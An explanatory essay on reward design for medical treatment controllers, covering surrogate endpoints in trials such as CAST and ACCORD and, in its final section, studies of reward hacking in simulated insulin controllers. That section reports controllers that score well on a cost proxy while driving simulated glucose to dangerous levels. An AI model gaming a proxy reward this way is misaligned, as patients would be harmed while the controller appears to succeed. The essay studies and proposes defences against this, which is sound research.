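| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
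| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play for one day, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the calculation is the same tomorrow, so the person plays again and ends up following the worst plan in the table. A treatment program that combined the immediate comfort of leaving a patient's drugs unchanged with the slow benefit of a stronger prescription could make the same error, recommending at every visit that the change wait until the next one.

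Pitis proves that no single reward that depends only on the current state and action can combine goals with different discount factors and keep today's plans consistent with tomorrow's choices. Adding one number per goal to the state solves this, because the program can then track how the goals' weights change as the plan proceeds. In the example, the weight of play relative to work falls by a factor of 0.5/0.9 each day. Play is worth 0.5 on the first day but only 0.28 on the second, less than the 0.3 for work, so the person starts work as planned. A medical program would have to carry these numbers from visit to visit, because resetting them at each visit would restart the postponement.

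### A penalty that backfired

Antibiotics present the same conflict between horizons, because a drug that helps today's patient can leave resistant bacteria for later ones. Lee and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Antibiotic Stewardship in a Simulated Hospital Ward*, trained a controller on a simulated ward of 200 patients over 30 days. Each day it picks one of three drugs for every patient. The reward adds up treatment success and subtracts penalties for resistance, cost and failure to cure. The resistance penalty, before weighting, is

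η(ρᵢ + 20ρ²)

where ρᵢ is the resistant share of the patient's own bacteria, ρ is the average share across the ward, and η sets the strength of the penalty.

With the main policy (η = 0.4), the average resistant share on the last day was 48 per cent, compared with 63 per cent under random prescribing, and 48 per cent of infected patients were cured, compared with 33 per cent. Lee and Liu then trained policies with η at 0.2, 1.5 and 3.5. The policy with the highest penalty on resistance ended with more resistance and fewer cures than the others, though it still beat random prescribing and two simple rules. It had almost stopped using the strongest drug, and Lee and Liu suggest that severe infections therefore cleared slowly, which gave resistant bacteria more time to spread.

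The growth rates in their model support this explanation. Before any drug, resistant bacteria grow by about 0.45 a day when there are few of them, and susceptible bacteria by 0.50. Subtracting each drug's kill rates gives the following:

| Drug | Daily growth of resistant bacteria | Daily growth of susceptible bacteria | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | +0.12 | −1.70 | 1.82 |
| Intermediate | +0.26 | −1.90 | 2.16 |
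| Strongest | −0.05 | −2.00 | 1.95 |

Only the strongest drug makes resistant bacteria decline, and even that drug doesn't do so in mild cases because the model halves its effect. The difference in the last column determines how fast the resistant *share* rises within a patient, and that share rises most slowly with the weakest drug. Since the penalty applies to the share, a controller that weighted the penalty heavily and looked only a few days ahead could choose the weakest drug while resistant infections kept growing.

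Raising the penalty on an outcome should not make a fully optimised policy incur more of that outcome. Such a policy would need gains elsewhere that outweighed the extra penalty, and those gains would have made it the better choice at the lower penalty too. So either training stopped short of the best policy, or the policy reduced the discounted penalties over the month but left more resistance on the final day. The result could also be due to chance, since Lee and Liu trained only one policy at each setting. They did not calibrate the simulated ward to hospital data, so the result is a warning about reward design, not about antibiotics.

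This is evidence against using a weight to control a long-term outcome, but replacing the weight with a limit might not help. In this ward, an algorithm that raises λ whenever resistance exceeds the limit would have pushed the policy further in the wrong direction. A limit would at least make the failure easy to see, because anyone could compare the final resistance with the agreed maximum.

### Who sets the targets

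With separate goals, people still need to know how treatment affects patients in the long term. A doctor who sets a glucose target has to know how it affects the kidneys, and a committee that limits a drug has to know its late harms. Critics can fairly say that the design moves the hardest problem from the program to people who may not be able to solve it either.

The starch solution in the sepsis trial is a good example. *Comparing the effect of hydroxyethyl starch 130/0.4 with balanced crystalloid solution*, the trial's protocol, explains that doctors traditionally used fluids of this type to stabilise the circulation quickly. This starch was the first choice for severe sepsis in Scandinavian intensive care, although researchers had hardly studied it in these patients. If experts had set a controller's limits then, they would probably have allowed the starch, and a controller rewarded for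 quick stabilisation might have used it often.

Supporters of separate goals reply that people can revise targets and limits as trial results come in. The 2025 update of the German *S3 guideline on sepsis* strongly recommends against the starch, citing pooled trials in which it caused 34 additional deaths per 1,000 patients. A hospital could apply that finding by removing the starch from the controller's list of permitted treatments. If the designers had instead built the old belief into a combined reward, they would have to change the reward, retrain the controller and test it again.

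This reply is convincing about what it takes to correct a mistake, but not about how soon anyone will discover the mistake. The patients treated before the trial had already received the starch. Late harms are especially easy to miss because few trials follow patients long enough to detect them. *What outcomes should be evaluated in critically ill patients?* cites a review of 73 randomised trials in intensive care, in which only 17.8 per cent of the trials followed patients for more than 30 days. The rest could not have detected the difference in deaths at day 90 that changed the advice on starch.

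## Does a short-term measure still track health once treatment targets it?

Critics of short-term rewards expect controllers to repeat the mistake that doctors made with the starch solution, because a program rewarded for improving a measurement will choose whatever treatment improves it. Supporters reply that improving some measurements has also improved health in many trials. For example, drugs that lower blood pressure also prevent strokes. The dispute also applies when short-term and long-term goals are kept separate, since a doctor who sets a glucose target for a pump assumes that reaching it will benefit the patient.

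### The surrogate paradox

A *surrogate paradox* occurs when a treatment improves the surrogate, patients with better surrogate values have better outcomes, and the treatment still makes outcomes worse. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* (Shafie Khorassani, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways this can happen. Two of them also violate Prentice's criterion. The treatment may do harm by a route that bypasses the surrogate, or the surrogate and the outcome may share a hidden cause.

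A drug can also improve the surrogate in some patients and worsen the outcome in others. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by 10 points in the 60 per cent of patients whose arteries are strong, and raises it by 5 points in the 40 per cent whose arteries are weak. Average blood pressure falls by 4 points. But if pressure causes strokes only in people with weak arteries, strokes become more common, even though the drug affects only blood pressure.

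### A correlation of 0.94 and a harmful treatment

Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Surrogates in Individualized Treatment Rules*, show how little a correlation can reveal about treatment. (They are not the team that built medR.) In their first example, the surrogate S and the outcome Y follow

S = A + αX + noise

Y = −A + αX + noise

Higher values of S and Y are better. A is 1 for treated patients and 0 for untreated ones, and X could be 1 for patients with a strong constitution and 0 for the rest. A and X are each 1 for a random half of the patients. The two noise terms are independent and have variance 1. Treatment raises S by 1 and lowers Y by 1 for everyone.

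A and X each have variance 1/4, so the covariance of S and Y is (α² − 1)/4 and each has variance (α² + 5)/4. The correlation is

(α² − 1) / (α² + 5)

At α = 10, the correlation between S and Y is 99/105, or about 0.94. A strong constitution raises both by 10 points, while treatment raises S by only 1 and lowers Y by only 1, so the correlation comes almost entirely from differences between patients that treatment does not affect. The surrogate seems even better among treated patients alone, where the correlation is 100/104, or about 0.96. But a controller rewarded for S would treat everyone and make everyone worse off.

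medR's survival score is a correlation of this kind, between recorded patients' total rewards and how they fared. The example proves that even a score of 0.94 would not rule out a reward that leads to harm. A randomised trial that measured Y would reveal the problem at once, since the treated group would average 1 point less.

As Yang and colleagues showed, a surrogate that is right about whether treatment helps each kind of patient is enough to find the best policy. This is no longer true when there is only enough treatment for some patients. In another example from Xu, Mao and their co-authors, treatment improves the surrogate by α + βX and the outcome by α − βX. With α = 3 and β = 1, the effects are:

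| Patients | Effect on surrogate | Effect on outcome |
|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | +3 | +3 |
| X = 1 | +4 | +2 |

Treatment helps everyone on both measures. If only half the patients can have it, the best policy treats those with X = 0, and the average gain over all patients is 1.5. A policy based on the surrogate treats those with X = 1 and gains 1.0, which is less than the 1.25 from picking patients at random. Shortages of dialysis machines or expensive drugs can create such limits. Choosing between several doses is also harder than deciding whether to treat, because the surrogate must be good enough to identify the best dose.

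### Measuring and predicting the loss

Xu, Mao and their co-authors call the loss from using a surrogate the *surrogate regret*:

R = E[Y(π_Y)] − E[Y(π_S)]

Here π_Y is the best policy for the outcome and π_S is the best policy for the surrogate. The regret is 1 point per patient in the first example. In the second, it is 0.5 when half the patients can have treatment and 0 when all of them can.

Surrogate regret is a better test of a reward than correlation, because it measures how much worse patients would do if the surrogate guided treatment. However, estimating it requires data on how treatment affects the outcome, and designers who turn to a surrogate usually lack those data. The method was applied to online advertising, where companies can soon see whether a website visit led to a sale.

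Shafie Khorassani and colleagues use past trials to estimate the risk that a new treatment will improve the surrogate but harm patients. They assume that the effects on the surrogate and the outcome vary between trials according to a joint normal distribution. Suppose treatments of one type improve the outcome by 1 point on average, with a standard deviation of 1 between trials, and the two effects have a correlation of 0.8. If a large new trial finds that the effect on the surrogate equals the average for that type, the expected effect on the outcome is 1 point, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. The chance of harm is then about 5 per cent. If the average benefit were only 0.3 points, with the same standard deviation and correlation, the chance of harm would be about 31 per cent.

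A treatment can improve a surrogate measure that tracks health and still harm patients, which is called the surrogate paradox. *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) criticizes some calculations of this risk for relying on strong assumptions, including normal distributions and linear effects. *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox* (Hsiao, Tian and Parast, 2025) uses one study that measured both the surrogate and the outcome to calculate how plausible the paradox becomes as a new study departs from the old one. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) applies a similar idea to learned surrogates, checking whether they stay aligned with treatment effects across a specified range of conditions. These methods can help decide how far to trust a surrogate, but they are unlikely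 to predict a harm unlike any in the earlier data.

### Extra heartbeats after a heart attack

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Beta blockers, which can suppress these beats, had already reduced deaths, but according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, it was unclear whether suppression was the reason. CAST therefore tested other drugs that suppress extra beats. Patients entered the randomised trial only if one of these drugs first cut their extra beats by at least 80 per cent, and they then received either that drug or a placebo.

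*Preliminary report* (1989) reports that the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of the trial's 2,309 patients. After an average of 10 months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of 725 on placebo. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final death counts as 63 of 755 patients on the drugs and 26 of 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated.

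In the first phase of CAST, doctors tried treatments, measured the surrogate (extra heartbeats) and kept what improved it, much as a controller searches for reward. Every patient who then took a drug in the trial had already improved on that measure. Records of treated patients would also have made the drugs look good, because patients whose extra beats were easy to suppress had about 40 per cent fewer arrhythmic deaths and cardiac arrests than those whose beats were hard to suppress. This was probably in part because their hearts were stronger.

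*Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* (Lane and Tinker, 2017) discusses one possible cause of the deaths. The drugs slow the electrical signal that spreads through the heart, which can let the signal circle back and start a dangerous rhythm.

Lane and Tinker also describe SWORD, a trial of the heart drug d-sotalol in similar patients. Doctors doubled the starting dose if the patient tolerated it and the QT interval, which reflects how long the heart takes to reset electrically after a beat, stayed below a limit. In the trial, 5.0 per cent of patients on the drug died, compared with 3.1 per cent on placebo. Raising the dose only within a safety limit therefore did not prevent harm. Lane and Tinker consider the permitted QT intervals unthinkable in a modern trial, so the result is stronger evidence against a loose limit than against limits in general.

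### Lower glucose and more deaths

The evidence on glucose is less clear than the evidence from CAST, but it matters more for controllers because designers often reward them for lowering glucose. The main warning is the ACCORD trial, reported in *Effects of intensive glucose lowering in type 2 diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008). The investigators randomised 10,251 patients at high risk of heart disease to a target HbA1c below 6 per cent or between 7.0 and 7.9 per cent. After a year, median HbA1c was 6.4 per cent in the intensive group and 7.5 per cent in the standard group. They stopped intensive treatment after an average of 3.5 years because 257 patients in that group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group. The hazard ratio for death was 1.22 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), so intensive treatment may have raised the death rate by as little as 1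 per cent or as much as 46 per cent.

The trial's main outcome combined non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths. It occurred in 352 patients on intensive treatment and 371 on standard treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reward based on that combined count would still have slightly favoured intensive treatment, even though more people died on it.

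Within the intensive group, patients with lower average HbA1c died less often. The excess deaths appeared only among those whose average stayed above 7 per cent despite intensive treatment, so very low glucose may not have been the main problem. A controller that raises the dose whenever glucose is high would treat these patients most aggressively.

Researchers still disagree about what caused the excess deaths. *Clinical and pathophysiological links between hypoglycemia and cardiovascular risk* attributes them to dangerously low glucose, but a commentary published by MDedge reports that neither low glucose shortly before death nor any particular drug clearly explained them. Designers therefore cannot assume that penalizing low glucose would have prevented the deaths.

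### Rosiglitazone

Questions about a single drug can remain open for decades. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved rosiglitazone in 1999 after short trials showed that it lowered glucose and HbA1c (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogate endpoints in trials*). In 2007, an analysis of 42 trials found that the odds of a heart attack were 43 per cent higher for patients taking the drug. European regulators took it off the market in 2010, and the FDA restricted its use.

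RECORD, a trial with 4,447 patients, was more reassuring. *Cardiovascular safety of non-insulin pharmacotherapy for type 2 diabetes* reports that after an average of 5.5 years, cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions were about as common with rosiglitazone as with older drugs (hazard ratio 0.99). Too few heart attacks occurred to settle whether the drug causes them. The FDA cited the trial when it eased its restrictions, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Relaxes Prescription, Use Restrictions for Avandia* (2013). The FDA (2015) later ended its remaining safety programme for the drug.

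*Updating insights into rosiglitazone and cardiovascular risk through shared data* (2020) analysed individual data from 21,156 patients in 33 trials. The odds of heart failure were 54 per cent higher on rosiglitazone (confidence interval 14 to 109 per cent higher). For heart attacks, the confidence interval ran from 8 per cent lower odds to 51 per cent higher. Rosiglitazone very probably causes heart failure, and there is no sign of the heart benefit that its effect on HbA1c might have suggested. But it is a weaker example of the paradox than CAST, because its effect on heart attacks is still uncertain.

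### HbA1c across 205 trials

Baechle, Scherler and colleagues (2022), in *Is HbA1c a valid surrogate for mortality in type 2 diabetes?*, examined 346 treatment comparisons from 205 randomised trials. If HbA1c were a good surrogate for survival, treatments that lowered it more should also have prevented more deaths. The correlation between the effects on HbA1c and on mortality was −0.01, and Baechle and colleagues concluded that HbA1c is not a valid surrogate for death from any cause.

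However, these trials had little chance of showing a benefit. They lasted a median of 26 weeks and recorded 361 deaths, about one for each comparison. In the analysis of relative risk, each percentage-point reduction in HbA1c was associated with 12 per cent fewer deaths, but the interval ran from 26 per cent fewer to 4 per cent more. Baechle and colleagues say their analysis of absolute risk rules out any useful effect. Yet only about 0.3 per cent of patients died, and the interval from that analysis is consistent with each percentage-point reduction preventing more than a third of those deaths.

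The analysis also excluded the large trials designed to count heart attacks and deaths, because patients in them could take other glucose-lowering drugs. Baechle and colleagues cite a review of such trials in which greater reductions in HbA1c correlated with fewer major cardiac events (correlation 0.88). They attribute any convincing effect on deaths in those trials to something other than lower glucose, which is plausible but unproven. HbA1c has therefore not been shown to be a valid substitute for survival, although the 205 trials don't rule it out.

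### Measures that held up

The best long-term evidence for glucose control comes from type 1 diabetes. In the 1980s, the Diabetes Control and Complications Trial randomised 1,441 people to intensive insulin treatment or the usual treatment of the time. HbA1c averaged about 7 per cent in the intensive group and 9 per cent in the other. After an average of 6.5 years, the intensive group had much less damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves. Researchers kept following the patients after the trial, when HbA1c in the two groups converged. After 17 years, the risk of a cardiovascular event was 42 per cent lower in the intensive group. After 22 years, 24 people in that group had impaired kidney function, compared with 46 in the other. After 27 years, 43 people in the intensive group had died, compared with 64 in the other.

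This trial strongly supports rewarding an insulin pump for lower glucose, because the disease and the drug are the same and the benefits came decades later. But it supports an HbA1c of about 7 per cent, not the lowest level a pump can reach. Severe low blood glucose was also about three times as common with intensive treatment.

The evidence for blood pressure and LDL cholesterol, the kind that builds up in artery walls, comes from many more patients. Ciani and colleagues list both among the surrogates that regulators have used to license drugs. In 2010, the Cholesterol Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 26 statin trials with about 170,000 patients. Lowering LDL by 1 millimole per litre reduced heart attacks, strokes and similar events by about a fifth and deaths by a tenth. In 2021, the Blood Pressure Lowering Treatment Trialists' Collaboration pooled 48 trials and found that lowering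 systolic pressure by 5 points reduced major cardiovascular events by about a tenth.

Bone density also still tracks health when drugs target it. *Endpoints for geroscience clinical trials* (Cummings and Kritchevsky, 2022) describes a pooled analysis of drugs that slow bone breakdown. Differences in how much the drugs raised hip bone density explained 73 per cent of the variation in how well they prevented hip fractures.

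Even these surrogates can fail to track health with a different kind of drug. Torcetrapib lowered LDL by about 25 per cent in a trial of some 15,000 patients, but it also raised blood pressure, and 93 people died on it, compared with 59 in the control group. Fluoride raised the bone density of the spine by 35 per cent in a trial of 202 women, but women who took it had three times as many fractures outside the spine as those on placebo.

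### What separates the successes from the failures

Cummings and Kritchevsky argue that the treatment's effect, the change in the surrogate and the change in the outcome must all lie on one causal pathway. Statins prevent heart attacks largely by lowering LDL, so measuring LDL captures most of this benefit. In CAST, the extra beats may have been mainly a sign of a damaged heart, and the drugs affected the heart in other ways.

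The effect on health therefore depends on the drug as well as the measurement. Metformin lowers HbA1c only modestly, but *Impact of Intensive Glycemic Treatment on Diabetes Complications* reports that in a large British trial of people with newly diagnosed type 2 diabetes, overweight patients on metformin had 36 per cent lower mortality than those on conventional treatment. SGLT2 inhibitors, a newer class of drugs, lower glucose by making the kidneys pass more of it into the urine. AJMC's *Deeper dive into rosiglitazone data reveals link to CV risk* reports that a trial designed to check their safety unexpectedly found in 2015 that they reduce heart failure, whereas rosiglitazone appears to increase it.

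How intensive the treatment is and which patients receive it may matter too. *Glucose control and cardiovascular outcomes* compares ACCORD with two other trials of intensive treatment in type 2 diabetes. Each pair of percentages in the table gives intensive treatment first and standard treatment second.

| Trial | Patients | Average years with diabetes | HbA1c at end | Patients with severe lows | Deaths on intensive treatment |
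|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCORD | 10,251 | 10 | 6.4% and 7.5% | 16.2% and 5.1% | 22% higher |
| ADVANCE | 11,140 | 8 | 6.4% and 7.0% | 2.7% and 1.0% | 7% lower (may be chance) |
| VADT | 1,791 | 11.5 | 6.9% and 8.4% | 21.1% and 9.9% | 6.5% higher (may be chance) |

Intensive treatment brought HbA1c to the same level in the ACCORD and ADVANCE trials, but deaths clearly rose only in ACCORD. A reward based on HbA1c alone would have been the same for both treatments.

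*Revisiting clinical trials on glycemic control and cardiovascular risk* (Ferreira, 2009) lists several differences that might explain this. HbA1c fell by 1.4 percentage points in the first four months of ACCORD, but by only 0.5 in the first six months of ADVANCE. More than 90 per cent of ACCORD's intensive group took a drug from rosiglitazone's class, compared with less than 20 per cent of patients in ADVANCE. Ferreira doubts that rosiglitazone was to blame, because ACCORD patients who took it did no worse. ACCORD patients without heart disease at the start also seemed to benefit from intensive treatment, but subgroup findings are often wrong. Since the drugs, the patients and the speed at which HbA1c fell all differed, the comparison cannot show which mattered.

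A surrogate can also track one outcome but not another. In ADVANCE, intensive treatment reduced kidney disease by 21 per cent but had no clear effect on heart attacks and strokes. HbA1c is therefore a more defensible reward for protecting the kidneys than for preventing deaths. Steno-2, another trial Ferreira describes, tested combined treatment of glucose, blood pressure and blood fats in people with type 2 diabetes and early kidney damage. The treatment reduced cardiovascular events and deaths over 13 years, but the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from lower glucose.

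### What a free choice of treatment adds

A trial tests a surrogate with particular drugs, doses and patients. A controller may have many more options, and training favours those that improve the surrogate most, whether or not any trial has tested them. In an invented example, each unit of a drug improves the surrogate by 1 point, but the effect on the patient's health at dose d is 4d − d², because side effects grow faster than the benefit.

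| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in surrogate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Change in health | 0 | +3 | +4 | +3 | 0 | −5 |

Trials that compared doses 1, 2 or 3 with placebo would all support the surrogate, and their results would be correct for those doses. But a controller rewarded for the surrogate alone would choose dose 5, which is worse than no treatment and gives a surrogate regret of 9.

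Adding a penalty for side effects helps only if the reward also measures the benefit accurately. Ciani and colleagues report that trials whose main outcome is a surrogate overestimate benefits by more than 40 per cent compared with trials that measure outcomes that matter to patients. A controller that weighed an exaggerated benefit against a correctly measured side effect would treat too aggressively.

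The risk that a short-term measure will stop tracking health is greatest when a controller can choose between drugs. A reward based only on HbA1c would not favor an SGLT2 inhibitor over rosiglitazone. An insulin pump gives only one drug, so its main risk is giving too much or too little, which researchers can study in simulated patients. Training methods that keep a controller close to doctors' past decisions reduce the risk of extreme doses, but they would not have excluded encainide or rosiglitazone, because doctors were already prescribing both.

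A safer design would limit the controller to drugs and doses for which trials have measured both the short-term measure and the health outcome in similar patients. An insulin pump for type 1 diabetes could still make most of its dosing decisions within those limits, but a sepsis controller rewarded for blood pressure could not, because trials comparing blood pressure targets have found no difference in deaths.

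## What simulated insulin controllers do with a flawed reward

Researchers can use simulated patients to study what a flawed reward leads to without risking overdoses in real ones. Several groups have used a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes to study *reward hacking*, in which a controller scores well on a *proxy reward* (a stand-in for its designers' goal) but fails at the goal itself. The simulator calculates the effect of every dose, so confounding is not a problem.

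### The simulated patient and the risk index

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) introduced this test of reward hacking, using an existing FDA-approved simulator. The simulated patient eats meals and wears a glucose sensor with noisy readings. Every 5 minutes, the controller receives the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses, 48 of each, and sets the next dose. A run lasts 20 days (5,760 steps) in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025).

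A risk index turns each glucose reading into a score for danger to the patient. Boris Kovatchev and colleagues developed the approach, and the later experiments use a version that Lalo Magni and colleagues published in 2007:

risk(b) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln b)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²

Here b is glucose in milligrams per decilitre. The reward at each step is the negative of the risk, so the highest possible reward is zero.

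| Glucose | 40 | 70 | 110 | 140 | 180 | 280 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 84 | 25 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 25 | 56 |

The logarithm makes risk increase much faster as glucose falls below 140 than as it rises above 140. A reading of 70 carries the same risk as one of 280, because low glucose can cause a seizure or loss of consciousness within minutes.

### More capable controllers, higher bills

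Pan and colleagues trained their controllers to lower glucose risk but judged them on expected cost, with a patient in mind who cannot easily afford treatment and wants the least expensive plan. The true reward was based on the cost of insulin, at $0.32 a unit, plus the expected cost of emergency visits for low glucose, at $1,350 each.

Pan and colleagues varied the controllers' capability by changing the size of their neural networks. Larger networks reduced risk further but gave more insulin, and their treatment cost more overall. At the study's prices, preventing one emergency visit saves as much money as about 4,200 units of insulin cost, so the larger networks must have used more than that much extra insulin for each additional visit they prevented. The true reward fell gradually as the networks grew in the insulin simulation, but it dropped suddenly at a certain size in four of the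 study's nine pairs of proxy and true rewards. Those four were all in simulations of traffic or COVID-19 policy. A sudden drop is more dangerous because tests on smaller networks give little warning of it.

Most doctors would call the larger insulin controllers an improvement because they made the patient safer. The result counts as reward hacking only because the study defined cost as the real goal. The study's measure of cost is also incomplete, because it leaves out dialysis and other treatment for late complications.

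### Training on cost and judging on health

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) reversed the two rewards, training the controller on the cost of treatment and using the risk index as the true reward. This arrangement is closer to what people fear from a badly designed medical reward, and later studies have kept it.

They also gave a definition of a reasonable proxy. It starts from a *reference policy*, an acceptable way of treating the patient that already exists. Here the reference policy imitated a conventional pump algorithm, which sets doses by a fixed formula. A proxy R̃ is *r-correlated* with the true reward R if

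r = correlation of R̃(s, a) and R(s, a) > 0

over the states s and doses a that occur under the reference policy. Reward hacking occurs when a controller optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. Cost met the definition of a correlated proxy, but a controller trained on cost alone did about eight times worse than the reference.

| Controller | True reward, in thousands |
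|---|---|
| Reference policy | −72.6 |
| Trained on cost alone | −599.0 |
| Cost, with a penalty for unfamiliar doses | −74.8 |
| Cost, with a penalty for unfamiliar states and doses | −47.6 |
| Trained on the risk index itself | −43.4 |

If these totals are plain sums over 5,760 steps, the controller trained on cost alone averaged a risk of 104, which corresponds to a glucose of about 590. A real patient at that level would need emergency treatment.

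### Staying close to a safe policy

The remedy in *Correlated Proxies* penalises a controller for taking the patient into situations that are rare under the reference policy, where nobody has checked that the proxy still tracks the goal:

maximise J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_ref), with λ = σ√(1 − r²)

J is the average discounted proxy reward, σ is the proxy's standard deviation under the reference policy, and μ is the share of time that a policy spends in each combination of state and dose, with later steps discounted. The distance between the two policies is

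χ² = Σ (μ_π − μ_ref)² / μ_ref

Dividing by μ_ref makes the penalty large when a controller spends much more time than the reference policy in states that are rare under that policy. Suppose there are only three states, and the reference policy keeps glucose in range 80 per cent of the time, high 18 per cent and very high 2 per cent. A controller that spends 85, 14 and 1 per cent of the time in these states has a χ² of 0.02. One that saves insulin and spends 10, 30 and 60 per cent of the time in them has a χ² of 17.5, almost all of it from the time at very high glucose.

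Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, for any policy that stays within situations the reference policy sometimes reaches,

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²]

Both gains are measured relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations. This bound would have caught the harmful treatment described earlier, whose surrogate had a correlation of 0.94 with the outcome. If the reference policy treats a random half of patients, a policy of treating everyone has a χ² of 1. The surrogate improves by only 0.1 standard deviations, which is less than the penalty of 0.33, so the bound does not support treating everyone.

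In the glucose simulation, the penalty on states and doses recovered about 86 per cent of the possible improvement over the reference policy. Penalising only the difference in doses, a common method in other applications, did slightly worse than the reference policy. Giving a little less insulin than usual looks harmless at each step, but over many hours it lets glucose drift far out of range. Some methods for training on hospital records also keep each of a controller's decisions close to what doctors chose. This result suggests that such methods may not keep patients in familiar states.

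The figure of 86 per cent is an optimistic estimate of what a designer could achieve, because the researchers tried several penalty strengths and reported the one with the best true reward. A designer who lacks the true reward cannot do this. With the same kind of penalty, a setting five times stronger than the best one scored −113.3 and a setting twenty times weaker scored −164.0, both worse than leaving the reference policy in place.

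### Repairing the proxy with feedback

A controller that must stay close to a poor reference policy can't become much better than that policy. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore correct the reward itself:

r̂(s, a, s′) = r_proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

The correction g is a neural network, and s′ is the state after the dose. Training repeats three steps:

1. Train a controller on the current reward.
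2. Compare its 20-day records with records from the reference policy, and note which record in each pair is better.
3. Refit g to all the comparisons so far.

The fit uses the Bradley–Terry formula, as in the sepsis study based on discharge summaries. In an invented example, a record with too little insulin has a proxy total of −10 because the treatment is cheap, and a record with adequate treatment has −14. If the adequate record is preferred, a correction of −6 lowers the cheap record's total to −16. The formula then gives an 88 per cent chance that the adequate record is preferred.

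Raising the adequate record by 6 would fit that comparison equally well. To choose between such corrections, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues minimise

L = L_pref + λ₁L⁺ + λ₂L⁻

L_pref measures how badly the corrected reward fits the comparisons. L⁺ penalises any correction to pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. For pairs the proxy ranked wrongly, L⁻ penalises corrections to the better record, so the program mostly learns to lower the reward for the worse one. Both penalties fade during training in case the assumptions behind them are wrong.

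They are partly wrong for insulin, since a reward based on cost also undervalues good but expensive treatment. Even so, the repaired reward produced better controllers than every alternative tested in this environment, including learning a reward from comparisons alone and staying close to the reference policy. The reference policy was weaker than the one in *Correlated Proxies* because it had learned from only a few demonstrations.

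The repair was incomplete, however. When the researchers trained a controller on the repaired glucose reward for much longer than they had during the repair, the controller's true performance eventually got worse. The reward apparently still contained errors that the comparisons had not exposed and that affected the controller only after enough training. In the traffic and COVID-19 simulations, longer training did not make performance worse.

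A program, rather than doctors or patients, generated the comparisons from the true reward, with some randomness, because collecting so many expert judgements would have cost too much. The experiment therefore shows that comparisons based on the risk index can recover much of it. Real specialists would have to judge records with 5,760 glucose readings each, and they might disagree with the index and with one another.

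### Preparing for the worst reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, keep the proxy but do not trust it. They consider every reward that has correlation r with the proxy under the reference policy, and look for the controller that does best under the least favourable of them:

maximise over π the minimum over R of J(π, R)

Searching through all these rewards would be impossible, but the minimum has an exact formula. If the proxy and the possible true rewards are scaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, the controller should maximise

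r × E[R̃] − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − E[R̃]²)

E[R̃] is the controller's average proxy reward. The first term is the part of the proxy gain that must carry over to the true reward. The second term is the largest possible loss from changes in behaviour that the proxy gain does not account for.

For example, suppose r = 0.9 and a controller improves the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 5, the worst case is 1.8 − 0.44 × 1 ≈ 1.4, so the controller must be better than the reference policy. The bound in *Correlated Proxies* would guarantee only 1.1. If χ² is 40, the worst case is 1.8 − 0.44 × 6 ≈ −0.8, so the controller could be worse than the reference policy despite the same proxy gain.

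Liu and colleagues compared their method with the penalty from *Correlated Proxies*. That penalty relies on a second neural network to estimate how unfamiliar each situation is, so they also tested a version that trained this network more thoroughly.

| Controller | Worst case | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty from *Correlated Proxies* | −27.5 | −49.7 |
| Same penalty, better estimate of unfamiliarity | −8.8 | −48.3 |
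| Optimised for the worst case | −1.7 | −48.2 |

The reference policy scored −79.7 on true reward. All three controllers clearly beat it on glucose risk and had lower costs. The new method greatly improved the worst case but hardly changed the actual result, and most of the worst-case gain came from the better estimate of unfamiliarity. Because of the scaling, the reference policy scores zero under every possible reward, so a worst case of −1.7 does not guarantee that the new controller is at least as good as the reference policy.

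The method also needs a value for r, which designers cannot calculate without the true reward. Liu and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and chose the one with the best worst-case result, which was 0.9 for glucose. This is a weak basis for the choice because, when a controller does well on the proxy, assuming a higher correlation rules out the most damaging rewards and makes the worst case look better, even if the assumption is false.

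### The "true" reward is also short-term

The later experiments use the risk index as the measure of what is good for the patient. Liu and colleagues describe the goal as keeping glucose safe and minimising long-term health risk, but their true reward contains only glucose. The simulated patient cannot develop kidney disease in 20 days, and the discount factor of 0.99 gives these controllers the same 8-hour horizon as the Diabeloop pump. In *Correlated Proxies*, training on the index itself produced the best glucose score, but the controller with the best score may not give the best treatment.

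The index could easily fail to reflect long-term health. A patient with a steady glucose of 110 and one with a steady 176 have the same risk score, about 3. By the usual conversion from average glucose, their HbA1c would be about 5.5 and 7.8 per cent. Trials of glucose lowering in real patients suggest that a difference of this size can affect the eyes and kidneys over many years, yet a controller trained on the index would receive the same reward for either glucose level.

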